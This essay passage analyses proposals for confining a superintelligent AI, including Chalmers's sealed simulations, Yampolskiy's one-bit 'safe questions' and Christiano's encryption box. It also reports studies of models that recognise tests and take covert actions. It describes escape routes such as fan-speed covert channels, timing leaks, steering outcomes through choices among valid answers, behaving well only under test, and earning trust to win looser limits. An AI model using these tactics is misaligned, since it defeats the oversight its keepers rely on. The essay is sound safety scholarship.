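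Much as Chalmers does, they imagine experts testing a perfectly confined superintelligence to decide whether to let it out. They ask whether anyone could guarantee that the experts decide correctly. They call a machine "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise.

The proof starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no single program can examine every program, together with its input, and always say correctly whether it will eventually stop. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would do exactly this:

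1. Suppose a program called Harm can examine any program and its input and always say correctly whether running it will harm humans.
2. Take any program T. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it can hurt nobody, and then does something harmful if T stops.
3. The new program harms humans if T stops, and otherwise harms nobody.
4. By examining the new program, Harm would therefore reveal whether T stops. It could do this for every T, which Turing proved impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

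This shows that no test for harm works on all programs. To apply the result to superintelligence, the article also assumes that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, and that the state of the world may supply it with any input. No method could then correctly determine, for every possible input, whether the machine would cause harm.

Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The response traces the core of the proof to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, and accepts it. But it argues that engineers don't need a method that works on every possible program, because they want to know about the particular program they have written. Mathematicians can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.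 Similarly, it is easy to predict what a program will do if it only prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Researchers in formal verification have proved mathematically that software as complicated as an operating system meets its specification.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They say that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted that way. CSER answers that engineers could design even a very capable AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people usually choose what to work on for a reason.

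CSER's argument is stronger. A machine that can run any program will not necessarily do so, and the proof gives no reason to think that high intelligence requires running programs indiscriminately. But the reply removes only an obstacle in principle, and even tiny programs can be very hard to predict in practice. In the preprint of their article, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) describe a machine with only five working states that takes 47,176,870 steps to stop. CSER agrees that complex AI systems may have unforeseen consequences.

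The preprint called containment itself impossible in principle, while the published article calls "total containment" impossible in principle. The article also allows that approximate methods might judge whether a machine is harmful with an error rate that is arbitrarily small but not zero. This conclusion is much milder than the article's title suggests, because people accept a small risk of error from every other safety test.

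The proof also does not show that a superintelligence would get out. A gatekeeper who locks up every system will never release a harmful one, and she fails to "contain" them in the article's sense only because she also locks up the harmless ones. In the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, Iyad Rahwan, a co-author of the article, explains that people could not tell whether a containment algorithm was still analysing a threat or had stopped to contain it, which would make the algorithm unusable. But they could keep the box shut while they waited. They might wait forever and never get to use the AI, which would make the confinement pointless in Chalmers's sense, but not impossible.

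Chalmers's argument applies only to a system that is intelligent, understands people and wants to leave. The harmful program in Alfonseca and colleagues' proof needs none of these traits and could be a few lines long. If gatekeepers could not be persuaded, Chalmers's argument would fail, but they would still have no universal test for harm. A proof that one particular AI was safe would be consistent with the theorem and could help a great deal with the problem Chalmers describes. Gatekeepers could commit to releasing a system only if a simple program had checked such a proof, and the system could not persuade that program. To write the proof, however, they would need an exact definition of harm to humans, which Alfonseca and colleagues take for granted. Somebody would have to decide whether the definition was good enough, and a superintelligence might persuade that person.

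## What is lost when the simulation is sealed completely

A system can manipulate its gatekeepers only if it knows, or can work out, something about them. Chalmers therefore wants to stop information from leaking in as well as out, so nobody should talk to the simulated AIs or give them access to information about us. This would make the simulation safer, but even if its makers could still watch it, the AIs could do less for people and might never become very intelligent. If they did, the people watching might not understand what they saw.

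### Hints of a designer

The design of the simulated world reveals something about its makers, however careful they are. Chalmers advises them to minimise quirks and any hint of a designer. In a footnote, he imagines an "unintelligent design" movement inside the simulation, whose members look for evidence of design that reveals their creators' weaknesses. He mentions Robert Sawyer's novel *Calculating God* as a fictional variant.

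An AI's most revealing hint that it is in a simulation might be that its world leaves something unexplained. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers whether an AI that had lived in nested simulations would mistake the real world for another one. It argues that a superintelligence would notice the difference, because reality would be the first place it had been that could explain everything it had seen and how it came to exist. If so, a superintelligence might notice the lack of such an explanation while it was still inside a simulation.

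Chalmers's less demanding design runs the minds separately from the simulated physics, so the inhabitants would find no brains to account for their thinking. Chalmers expects them to become dualists, but a superintelligent inhabitant might also suspect that its mind was running on a machine somewhere else. The more demanding design would supply the missing explanation by including brains in the simulated physics.

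Even in a world without quirks, the inhabitants could still wonder whether they were simulated. They could apply to themselves Prinz's argument that we are probably simulated beings, and they would be right. They would only need the idea of a computer powerful enough to simulate a world, which they would probably reach on their way to superintelligence.

Even if the inhabitants work out that designers probably exist, they may not know how to influence them. Some designers might release the most peaceful inhabitants, others might release the most inventive, and others might shut down any world whose inhabitants seemed to be performing for an audience. Chalmers gives no example of a strategy that would work for an AI++ with no other information. A superintelligence could narrow the possibilities somewhat, since anyone who builds a world presumably wants something from it and has limited computing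 power. But it could learn much more from a library of human books, so keeping information out should help even if the inhabitants can still guess.

### What a system ignorant of people could do for them

Sotala and Yampolskiy note that a system that knows less about humans can do fewer tasks for them. They expect artificial general intelligence to have a robust understanding of natural language, and nobody can understand English without learning a good deal about the people who speak it. Their examples of jobs that machines are already taking over include customer service and searching for legal documents, which both involve working with what people say and write.

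Curing human diseases, one of the main benefits Chalmers expects, requires knowledge of human bodies. The makers might try to supply biology without psychology, but a superintelligence that studied our brains and hormones could probably work out much of how we behave.

Mathematics is more promising because a proof discovered in a sealed world is valid in ours. But the makers could not ask for a particular proof, since asking would be communication. They would have to wait until the inhabitants took an interest in the problem, or build the problem into the simulated world, perhaps by making food easier to find for anyone who solved it. Chalmers tells them to avoid quirks like that.

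A machine can become very capable without learning from people. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and it beat the strongest existing programs. However, the rules of a board game completely define the task, and nobody has a similarly complete set of rules for running a hospital. People could also use what AlphaZero discovered because they already played the same games.

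Developers trained the leading AI models of 2026 on enormous quantities of human text, which gave the models most of their command of language and much of their knowledge of science and people. A superintelligence developed from these models would already have the information about us that Chalmers wants to withhold. To follow his advice strictly, developers would have to replace the training method that made their systems useful.

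### When the subject recognises the test

Chalmers's watchers learn less from a test if a dangerous system can tell it is being tested. Suppose again that a dangerous system always passes when it recognises the test, and otherwise passes one time in ten. A pass then cuts the probability of danger from 50% to 9% if the system never recognises the test, but only to 35% if it recognises the test half the time, and to 48% if it recognises it nine times in ten.

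Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The models had to judge whether each one came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that given one transcript from a test and one from real use, it would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

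Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes what a model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides evidence that it does. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. In experiments that altered this reasoning, awareness of a test made covert actions less common, and unawareness made them more common. The researchers therefore could not rule out that the model behaved better partly because it recognised the tests.

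By early 2026, the problem was serious enough to stop an assessment. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published that February, describes preliminary tests by Apollo Research on an early version of the model. Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model frequently said it was being tested. Apollo therefore doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and it gave no formal assessment.

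This evidence doesn't show that the models were hiding bad intentions, because a model might recognise a test and behave no differently, or behave better simply because the test reminds it of the rules. In all three cases, though, the models had read a great deal of human text, including descriptions of AI tests. An AI that had never heard of humans would find it much harder to know what they test for, so the inward seal should make Chalmers's observations more trustworthy.

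A complete seal also makes observations of the AI less relevant, because the watchers most need to know how it would treat people, and there are no people in its world. It might be kind to its neighbours because they are as powerful as it is, or because it values minds like its own. Chalmers warns that if a system values human existence only as one form of conscious or intelligent life among others, our chances of survival are unclear. The makers could add simulated humans to see how the AI treats them, but these would give it detailed information about human beings.

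Release would also change the AI's situation completely, because it would learn that its old world was a simulation, and perhaps that its makers had been judging it. If *If Anyone Builds It* is right that a superintelligence could tell reality from the simulations it came from, a dangerous system would not need to detect the test while it was under way. It could behave well in any world that contained no explanation of how the system came to exist, and do as it liked in the first world that contained one.

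### Growing a mind without copying one

The seal also limits how the makers could create an intelligent system. In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers says his case for human-level AI should rest mainly on brain emulation, the copying of a brain in software, and only secondarily on simulated evolution. But an emulated human would bring its memories and human psychology into the simulation. Makers who wanted a complete seal would have to rule out emulation and rely on simulated evolution, or on machine learning that used no human data.

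Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, two of the commentators, point out that our existence is poor evidence that evolution readily produces intelligence, because only beings who had evolved intelligence could ask the question. It may have evolved on very few planets. Chalmers takes the objection seriously, but he is fairly sympathetic to a principle that favours theories that imply more observers. He also agrees that octopuses, which evolved intelligence separately from us, are some evidence that it is not extraordinarily rare. He adds that artificial evolution need not repeat natural history, as long as a relevantly similar process produces an intelligent system.

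If Shulman and Bostrom's worry is justified, the makers might have to run an enormous number of worlds to get one with intelligent inhabitants. If the worlds were completely sealed, the makers would not know which one had intelligent inhabitants, or whether any did.

### Growth on a fixed computer

Once intelligence appears, it has to grow on whatever hardware the makers have provided. In Chalmers's less computationally demanding design, minds without special access to their own code might still build computers inside their world and create AI on those, but Chalmers notes that this would bring back the limits of simulating everything physically. If the host needs a thousand operations to simulate one operation of a computer in the simulated world, an AI on that computer runs a thousand times more slowly than it would on the host. If the AI then builds another simulation with the same inefficiency,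 the minds at the next level run a million times more slowly.

Computing power matters even more if intelligence stops rising. Chalmers argues that, even near the limits of what algorithms can achieve, greater speed and larger numbers might produce something very close to AI++. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses over five years. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so if the project had 500 geniuses, the being would need roughly 79 billion times the computing power of one mind running at human speed. On a fixed computer, the makers would have to trade the number of minds against their speed.

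Better algorithms could still raise intelligence without extra hardware. In his 2012 commentary *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter doubts that they could cause an intelligence explosion. He distinguishes this from a speed explosion, because minds that only think faster, in a world that has sped up with them, notice no difference and become no more intelligent.

Sorting shows how much software can contribute and why the gains may end. Comparing every item with every other takes about a trillion comparisons for a million items. A good method takes about 20 million, or 50,000 times fewer, but mathematicians have proved that no method based on comparisons can do substantially better. Designing minds may be nothing like sorting, and it may leave room for improvement for a very long time. Hutter's doubt is reasonable, but nobody knows where the limit lies or whether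 it is far above human intelligence.

The makers could also replace the host with a faster computer. This need not give the inhabitants any information because, as Chalmers concedes to Hutter, they may have no way to detect a speedup that affects everything in their world equally. If the makers sped up only the minds to save computing power, the inhabitants would see their surroundings slow down. The makers are therefore limited by how much computing power they can afford and whether they know when more would help. If they cannot look inside, they have to buy more without knowing whether it will help.

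Chalmers thinks slow growth "may not be a bad thing", because it would let people examine early AI and AI+ without worrying about an explosion. He is right about testing these systems. But a computer too small to support AI++ would avoid the danger of confining one only by never producing it, so it would be no use to anyone who builds the simulation to obtain a superintelligence's discoveries.

### Whether intelligence needs a world

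In his commentary *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues that superintelligence could not arise in a closed system, because intelligence depends on a body and on constant, detailed interaction with an environment. He expects it to emerge instead from a network of people, computers and other technologies, which he calls the global brain.

Chalmers answers that if intelligence needs a body and surroundings, the AI's makers can provide them. They could put the AI in a robot body among other intelligent systems, or simulate its physical and cultural environment along with its brain. This might take more resources, but it would not otherwise affect his argument. Heylighen also suggests that a lack of values might slow an intelligence explosion until it levels off. Chalmers finds this intriguing, but says Heylighen's only stated reason is that values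 require a rich environment, so the worry does not apply to an AI that has one.

A simulated body in a simulated forest still has to find its way around, which is a good answer to the claim that a program could never be intelligent. The answer works less well for a sealed simulation, because the makers have to get a rich environment from somewhere. The easiest way to give an AI a culture is to copy ours, with its languages, tools and stories, but that would tell the inhabitants nearly everything about us. The makers could let the inhabitants develop their own culture, but this might take thousands of simulated years and a large population whose minds all have to share the same computer. Outsiders might also find the resulting culture very hard to understand.

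If Heylighen is right about the global brain, the difficulty is worse, because humans would be working parts of the superintelligence and a simulation that kept out everything human would lack those parts. But his objection does not establish that any of its parts must be human. A network of simulated minds and machines could have the same structure, and he would need a further reason to think that only people could play those roles.

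### A society that looks like noise

Suppose the makers overcome all this and a superintelligent society flourishes inside the simulation. Chalmers's scheme assumes that they could learn something by watching it, but Hutter doubts that they could do so for long. *Hutter on Singularity*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a passage in which Hutter imagines an "inward explosion". A fixed amount of matter turns into ever more efficient computers until it becomes computronium, matter that computes as efficiently as physics allows. A virtual society lives on these computers and keeps changing.

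The simulated society soon moves too fast for outsiders to follow. They can record events and play them back in slow motion, but they keep falling further behind, and eventually their equipment cannot keep up. If the inhabitants lived a million times faster than we do, about 2,700 years of their history would pass in one of our days.

Hutter's other reason comes from information theory. A message contains redundancy when some of it is predictable from the rest. In English, for example, u nearly always follows q, so a code could omit the u and a reader could restore it. An efficient code removes everything predictable, and what is left looks like random noise to anyone who does not know the code. Hutter suggests that a society of increasing intelligence might use its resources so efficiently that outsiders would find it harder and harder to distinguish from noise. They could still measure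 some coarse statistical properties, as a physicist measures the temperature of a gas without following its molecules, but they might not realise they were looking at intelligence.

Chalmers partly disagrees. He thinks that even an inward explosion is likely to have effects outside, and that an outward one, which takes over more and more matter, might involve a brief period of interaction with outsiders, "or alternatively, sudden death". But he agrees that outsiders would probably not observe the entire process. He is also more confident than Hutter that insiders would notice the explosion, because some processes in their world would probably not speed up and better algorithms would change the quality of their thinking, not just its speed.

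His reply about effects outside does not help the makers of a sealed simulation, because the seal is there to prevent such effects. The makers would have to rely on what they could see through the window.

The makers would, however, have advantages over Hutter's outsiders. They control the host computer, so they can slow the whole society down or stop it and study a snapshot. Hutter suggests that freezing, copying or even killing AIs might be ethically acceptable if there were many of them or if backups existed. Chalmers objects to switching off conscious systems but not to slowing them down. The makers also have access to both the inhabitants' messages and the programs used to read them, which helps because a compressed file looks random until someone runs the program that expands it.

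These advantages deal with the speed and perhaps the compression, but not the difficulty of the ideas. A dog can't understand a lecture on advanced mathematics, however slowly it is played. Slowing the simulation also slows the society's development, because a society that runs at our speed takes a thousand of our years to live through a thousand of its own. The makers could look at only occasional days, but they would then have to understand a civilisation from scattered moments in its history, and they might never see a dangerous plan.

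Hutter's argument applies most strongly at the end of an intelligence explosion. Early AI and AI+ would be closer to our level, and watchers could easily recognise some of their behaviour, such as fighting or sharing food, if they had bodies in a simulated landscape. The watchers would therefore understand the systems less as the systems became more dangerous.

### Simulations that nobody watches

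Hutter's coarse measurements resemble the statistics Chalmers has in mind in his reply to Prinz. Prinz gives two reasons why superintelligent beings would simulate worlds. First, if Chalmers is right, people would do it themselves as a step towards AI++. Second, a superintelligence could choose between actions by simulating the results of each, much as a chess master thinks through possible games before moving. Prinz adds that, in a world as complex as ours, this might be the only way to make the best decisions.

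The unobserved simulations in Chalmers's reply, which yield only statistics at the end, still leak by the standard of his 2010 argument, but the leak could be very small. A count between zero and a million takes 20 bits to record, less than three letters of ordinary computer text.

The purpose of the statistics matters more than their size. Prinz's chess master needs to know only which simulated world turned out best, but he uses the answer to decide what to do next. If inhabitants guessed what he was comparing, they could affect his choice by making their world turn out better or worse. An average over many worlds is much harder to influence. If a million worlds each produce a score from 0 to 100, the inhabitants of one world can move the average by at most 0.0001 points. If the makers look only for the highest score, a single world can determine the result.

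Averaging statistics across simulated worlds gives less protection if their inhabitants think alike. Superintelligent beings of the same design might all realize that somebody could be collecting statistics and, without communicating, respond in the same way. Their combined effect on the average could be large. The makers could reduce this risk by using many different designs, or by collecting the statistics before any inhabitants became superintelligent.

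Some important questions suit this method because a few columns of figures would do much to answer them. Chalmers says that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis about intelligence and design ability, and he is mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on it. The makers of a large collection of unwatched simulations could gather evidence about the thesis by recording how much more intelligent each generation was than the one before, and checking whether the gains held steady or shrank. They could also count how many societies destroyed themselves before reaching AI++.

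To get the figures, though, the makers would first have to write a program that could recognise and measure intelligence without their help. Daniel Dennett objects that any measure humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers answers that such a measure would at least capture something we care about. This is a fair defence of his argument for a singularity, but it is less reassuring here, because a program designed to detect human-like intelligence might record nothing in a world full of minds whose communication looks like noise, and the makers could not discover the mistake without observing the simulation.

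Statistics would also be a poor basis for deciding whether to release a particular system. If the makers learned that 98% of the AIs of a certain design had treated weaker inhabitants well, they still wouldn't know whether the one they wanted to release was among the other 2%, or whether it would treat humans the same way. To find out, they would have to examine that system closely, and then it would no longer be in a simulation that nobody watched.

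## Yampolskiy's reply: questions with one-bit answers

Statistics from unwatched simulations would help with few practical problems, because nobody could ask the inhabitants anything. Yampolskiy would let people ask questions but limit the system's replies to almost nothing. *Leakproofing the singularity* appeared in the first 2012 issue of the Journal of Consciousness Studies as one of 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper. Chalmers counts only three of the 26 as mainly about how people should handle a singularity, and Yampolskiy's is the one about confinement.

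### Confinement with authorised messages

Yampolskiy defines the AI confinement problem as restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, without authorisation from the people in charge of its confinement. He takes the distinction between legitimate and covert channels from Lampson, who wanted to stop a program from leaking a customer's secrets to the program's owner. Yampolskiy wants to protect people from the program itself, so information going in matters too, because the AI could use it to plan.

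In Lampson's problem, the owner can also agree on a code with the program in advance, but a confined AI may have nobody outside waiting for a signal. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy describes an AI that uses its processor's cooling fan to send hidden signals in Morse code. A guard who heard the fan change speed would have to realise that this was a message and then decode it. Such covert channels are less useful to an AI than to Lampson's program, at least until the AI has persuaded somebody to help it.

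An authorised answer is a leak by Chalmers's standard but not a breach of confinement by Yampolskiy's. Changing the definition doesn't make the answer safe, so Yampolskiy also needs rules about what to authorise. He ranks levels of communication from unrestricted to none. Complete isolation is the most secure, but, as Chalmers pointed out, it makes the AI useless. Yampolskiy therefore chooses a level in between, at which people ask only what he calls safe questions.

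A safe question has restricted answers, and a human could find the right one "without any help from superintelligence". Yampolskiy rejects open-ended questions because the AI could use its answers for social engineering. A group of experts could review each question before anyone put it to the AI. All supervision, maintenance and interaction would go through unintelligent programs that cannot release the AI.

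### Two candidate cures

Suppose a scientist has two potential cures for cancer. She could develop and test either without the AI, but each would take about three years, and she thinks they are equally likely to work. If she starts with the wrong one, people will still get a cure, but three years later. So she asks the AI which to try first.

Yampolskiy considers this question safe for three reasons. The two answers are equally likely to be right. The scientist could find the answer herself, so the AI's help would speed up progress but "in no way change the outcome". The answer also fits into a single bit, which makes it hard to hide another message in it. He compares the AI to a very lucky guesser in a multiple-choice test.

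Suppose exactly one of the cures works. If the scientist tosses a coin, she is equally likely to finish in three years or in six, so she takes 4.5 years on average. A correct hint reduces this to three years and a malicious one raises it to six, a difference of a year and a half on average either way. If the hint is right with probability p, she takes 3p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 3p years on average, so she gains by following it whenever it is right more than half the time.

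The proposal is attractive because it limits the loss. However clever the AI is, it cannot make her search last longer than six years, and it could have taken that long if she had relied on the coin. Her trials will also show whether the hint was right. If she found that the AI's hints were always wrong, she could do the opposite and finish in three years every time.

The requirement that both answers be equally likely helps here, although Yampolskiy's definition would make sense without it. If the evidence favoured one cure by 60 to 40, the scientist would start with that one and take 4.2 years on average. A correct hint would then save her only 1.2 years, while a malicious one would add 1.8. Even odds maximise the time she can save with a correct hint and minimise the time she can lose to a malicious one. But few real choices are so evenly balanced, and requiring even odds would exclude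 many useful questions.

### What twenty answers can carry

One yes-or-no answer can distinguish two messages, and each further answer doubles that number, so k answers can distinguish 2^k messages. Twenty answers can distinguish 1,048,576. In 1974, astronomers at the Arecibo radio telescope sent a 1,679-bit picture into space. It included a human figure, the structure of DNA and a map of the solar system. A laboratory that asked an AI ten yes-or-no questions a day would receive that many bits in less than six months.

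These figures overstate the danger if each question has only one right answer. The AI could then send a message of its own only by answering some questions wrongly, and people would eventually notice. The computer scientist Paul Christiano draws the same distinction in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010). If a problem has a unique answer that a program can verify, the AI's owners can arrange to see the answer only if it passes the check. But if the problem has several solutions, the AI can influence its owners by choosing which one to provide.

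Yampolskiy's example does not guarantee a unique answer, because he says only that the cures have about an equal chance of working. If each has an independent 50% chance, exactly one works half the time, both work a quarter of the time, and neither works a quarter of the time. A hint saves time only when exactly one works, so the average saving falls to nine months. In the other cases, the AI can give whichever answer suits it, and nobody could call it wrong. Over twenty such questions, it would have an average of ten free choices, enough to distinguish 1,024 messages.

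Even so, nobody would be trying to decode a message from a series of hints about drugs. A more serious risk is what people do with the answers. Suppose each answer decides the next step of a research programme, and the next question depends on the result. After twenty steps, the AI has selected one of 1,048,576 possible programmes. The experts have reviewed twenty questions and forty possible answers, each harmless on its own, but not the million or so combinations. Reviewing those at one minute each would take about two years without a break.

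The experts could reduce this risk by approving only unrelated questions, or by erasing the system's memory after each answer, in line with Lampson's rule for confined programs. An AI with no record of its earlier answers will have difficulty planning across twenty of them. However, a research programme benefits most from questions that build on earlier results, and a question that describes the current state of the research may allow the AI to infer its earlier answers.

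Short answers do make the unintelligent programs easier to trust. Hackers regularly exploit flaws in unintelligent programs, so a superintelligence presumably could too. But a program that accepts only one bit has two possible inputs, and its makers can try both. They could also try all 1,048,576 inputs of a program that accepts twenty bits. A program that accepts 256 bits has more than 10^77 possible inputs, too many to try. Yampolskiy claims that his protocol is "verifiably secure against information leaking", even if the AI has read a full description of it. This is plausible for the content of a one-bit answer, but the makers would still have to control when the answer arrives, since the AI could otherwise send information through its timing.

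### The supply of safe questions

The scientist can ask her question only because she already has two candidate cures. A one-bit answer cannot describe a third that nobody has thought of, which is the kind of discovery people hope to get from a superintelligence.

The proposal is more useful when people can list many possibilities but cannot feasibly try them all. Suppose one of n candidate cures works and each takes three years to test. If the scientist tests them one after another in random order, she needs 3(n + 1)/2 years on average to find the cure, compared with three years if she has a correct hint.

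| Candidate cures | Bits needed to name one | Average years in random order | Average years a correct hint saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 4 | 25.5 | 22.5 |
| 64 | 6 | 97.5 | 94.5 |

Doubling the list roughly doubles the time a hint saves, but naming a candidate takes only one more bit. In practice, laboratories would test several drugs at once, so a hint would save them fewer years, though it would still spare them the cost of the failed trials. Searches for mineral deposits or new alloys involve similar choices. There are probably plenty of such valuable questions, provided the rules permit more than two answers. But the experts would have to check every item on a longer list, because a malicious AI could choose any item they had misjudged.

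Some questions fit Yampolskiy's definition but are still dangerous. A laboratory could find out without the AI which of two mutations makes a virus spread faster, and the answer takes one bit. The experts would have to reject this question because people might misuse a correct answer, whether or not the AI is trying to escape. They would also have to reject the question of whether a design for a more powerful AI is safe. It has only two answers, but people may not be able to find the right one by themselves, and if they discovered a mistake by building the machine, they might lose much more than three years.

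The AI also has to understand what people are asking. A contributor to *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, an online discussion, concluded that no question to a powerful oracle is safe until somebody has verified how it interprets grammar. This is a strong objection to open-ended questions, because an AI that misreads one can produce an answer nobody wanted or expected. The damage is limited in the example of the two cures, because an AI that took "try first" to mean "sell first" would still have only two possible answers, though the scientist would unknowingly be following commercial advice.

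### Whether a faster cure is the same outcome

Yampolskiy's claim that the AI's help would not change the outcome is hard to accept as it stands, since the hint is valuable only because it brings the cure sooner. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year. If the cure prevented a tenth of those deaths, having it a year and a half earlier would save about 1.5 million lives.

A narrower claim is easier to defend. Anything the AI brings about could also have happened without it, because the scientist could have tossed a coin and started with the same cure. This rules out many outcomes, such as the scientist connecting the AI to the internet, since no coin toss between two drugs would lead her to do that.

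But two results that could both happen by chance are not necessarily equally good. Suppose one cure is a pill and the other is a modified virus, which laboratories around the world would have to learn to produce. The scientist may be right that both are equally likely to cure cancer but overlook how differently people could misuse them. If both would work, she may develop only the one she tries first. The AI would then have decided whether a new industry of modified viruses emerged.

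To exploit such a choice, the AI would have to foresee its effects better than the experts who approved the question. Its ability to do so depends on what it knows about the world, and it may learn a great deal from the question itself. The answer takes one bit, but the information needed to reach it could fill thousands of pages. Besides human biology, the AI would probably need the results of earlier trials, from which it could learn how people outside test medicines and how long the tests take. Yampolskiy therefore has to give up much of the restriction Chalmers wanted on information reaching the AI.

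### After a run of good answers

Suppose the AI gives ten correct hints in a row, in cases where only one of two drugs worked. Guessing would produce this result about once in 1,024 attempts, so the scientist can be confident that the AI knows a lot about drugs. But she has learned very little about its intentions because, as in Chalmers's simulated tests, a dangerous system trying to gain people's trust would also give correct hints.

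The record would probably still influence her. She might want to know why the fourth drug worked, or whether the AI could think of a better one. Letting it choose among four candidates instead of two would add one bit. Asking how confident it was would add a few more, and a sentence of explanation would add hundreds. Each step would seem small compared with the years the AI had already saved, and patients would be dying while the experts deliberated. The AI would not need to argue for any of this, because its correct answers would be persuasive enough.

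Yampolskiy's unintelligent programs can block a second bit, but people wrote those programs and can rewrite them to allow longer answers. If the AI gains freedom this way, it will not have broken the protocol, since its owners will have authorised every step.

In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy says that long-term, secure confinement is unlikely and that he hopes to give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argues more generally that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He therefore shares much of Chalmers's pessimism about confining a superintelligence, but unlike Chalmers, he thinks people could get something useful from one in the meantime.

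### Running the system under encryption

Stronger confinement might seem to make such rationing of answers unnecessary. One of the most ambitious proposals uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without being able to read them. In a toy version, the owner of a secret key, 7, encrypts numbers by multiplying them by 7, so that 3 becomes 21 and 5 becomes 35. Someone without the key can add 21 and 35 to get 56. The owner then divides by 7 and gets 8, the sum of the original numbers.

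Anyone could break this toy code, but secure versions can run entire programs in encrypted form. The cryptographer Craig Gentry showed that such a scheme exists if a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points) is too hard for computers to solve.

Christiano proposes using one to contain an AI that may be hostile, while getting it to design a friendly AI:

1. People run the AI in encrypted form, with whatever information it needs. Everything it writes stays encrypted.
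2. They destroy the AI. A program that also works under encryption then checks whether the AI has written the code of a new AI that passes a formal test of friendliness.
3. They decrypt a single bit, which tells them whether the code passed.
4. If it did, they run the new AI under encryption and decrypt only its output.

Before the third step, the box is very nearly leakproof. If the AI's activity had any effect that a computer could detect, an observer could use it to distinguish the encrypted AI from a harmless encrypted program, which would break the encryption. So as long as the encryption holds and the secret key is out of the AI's reach, it could not send a message by varying the computer's heat or fan speed.

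But people can't benefit from what the AI has written without decrypting something, and whatever they can read is a leak in Chalmers's sense. Encryption can close the covert channels, but the output channel still has to carry a readable answer. Christiano accepts this and says that his scheme needs to screen the output automatically, in a way that leaves the AI too little room to do harm.

The bit that people decrypt in the third step resembles one of Yampolskiy's restricted answers, because it tells them only whether the code has passed. The fourth step is far riskier, because the new AI can send out a message much longer than one bit, and people have only the friendliness test to assure them that it is harmless. Christiano grants that certifying friendliness is probably "incredibly difficult". A reader of his post thought people were very unlikely to reach a point where they could verify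 an AI built by a hostile superintelligence but still could not build a friendly one themselves.

Yampolskiy recommends encryption for a different purpose, which is to prevent the AI from analysing itself. He would give the AI important parts of its own program only in encrypted form, which it could still use for computation or self-improvement. This might make it harder for the AI to find weaknesses in its confinement, but it would not make the answers safer to read.

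Encryption is also very slow. According to *FHE Can't Save Us*, a 2024 forum post, fully homomorphic encryption makes computation 1,000 to 1,000,000 times slower. In the post's own example, multiplying two encrypted numbers takes about nine seconds, which is billions of times longer than the nanoseconds an ordinary computer needs. Even at the lowest estimate, a calculation that normally takes a day would take 2.7 years. If the scientist waited that long for a correct hint and then tested the cure, she would need 5.7 years in all. Tossing a coin and starting at once would take her only 4.5 years on average.

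Faster methods may reduce the overhead, but even if the box were unbreakable and had no overhead, somebody would have to decide what to decrypt, and whoever held the key would be a gatekeeper. *FHE Can't Save Us* suggests dividing the key among several parties so that a minimum number must agree, which has the same advantages and weaknesses as requiring several gatekeepers to approve a release.

### Chalmers's doubt about never releasing the system

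In his 2012 reply, Chalmers called Yampolskiy's article "excellent" and its analysis thorough. He found it especially interesting that the problem had antecedents in Lampson's work. He did not discuss safe questions or say whether they answer his dilemma. He described the leakproof singularity here as confining an AI, at least in the early stages, so that it cannot escape. This standard is much less demanding than his original ideal, and a system that gives one-bit answers could meet it.

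Chalmers's one disagreement was with Yampolskiy's view that people should never release the AI. He was "not sure" he agreed if people had reason to believe it was benign. He wrote that as technology progresses, somebody will probably produce an unconfined AI+ anyway, and it would presumably be better if the first one were benign.

This is a good reason to want a benign system early, but Chalmers's objection to another proposal also applies to his own. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", an AI+ that would stop anyone from building more AI+ systems until people understood the risks better. Chalmers replied that a nanny would be much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so more intelligent ordinary systems would exist by the time it was ready. It is likewise harder to build an AI that people have good reason to believe is benign than one that nobody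 has checked. Unless the careful developers are far ahead, the first unconfined AI+ will probably come from developers who skipped the checks.

Yampolskiy's rules would also make it hard to find out whether a system was benign. Unlike Chalmers, he has no plan to release the AI, so his rules can let its keepers see almost nothing of it. If the keepers later wanted to release it, they would have only its one-bit answers as evidence, and would have to relax the rules to learn whether release was safe.

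## Replies that change what the system gains from its answers

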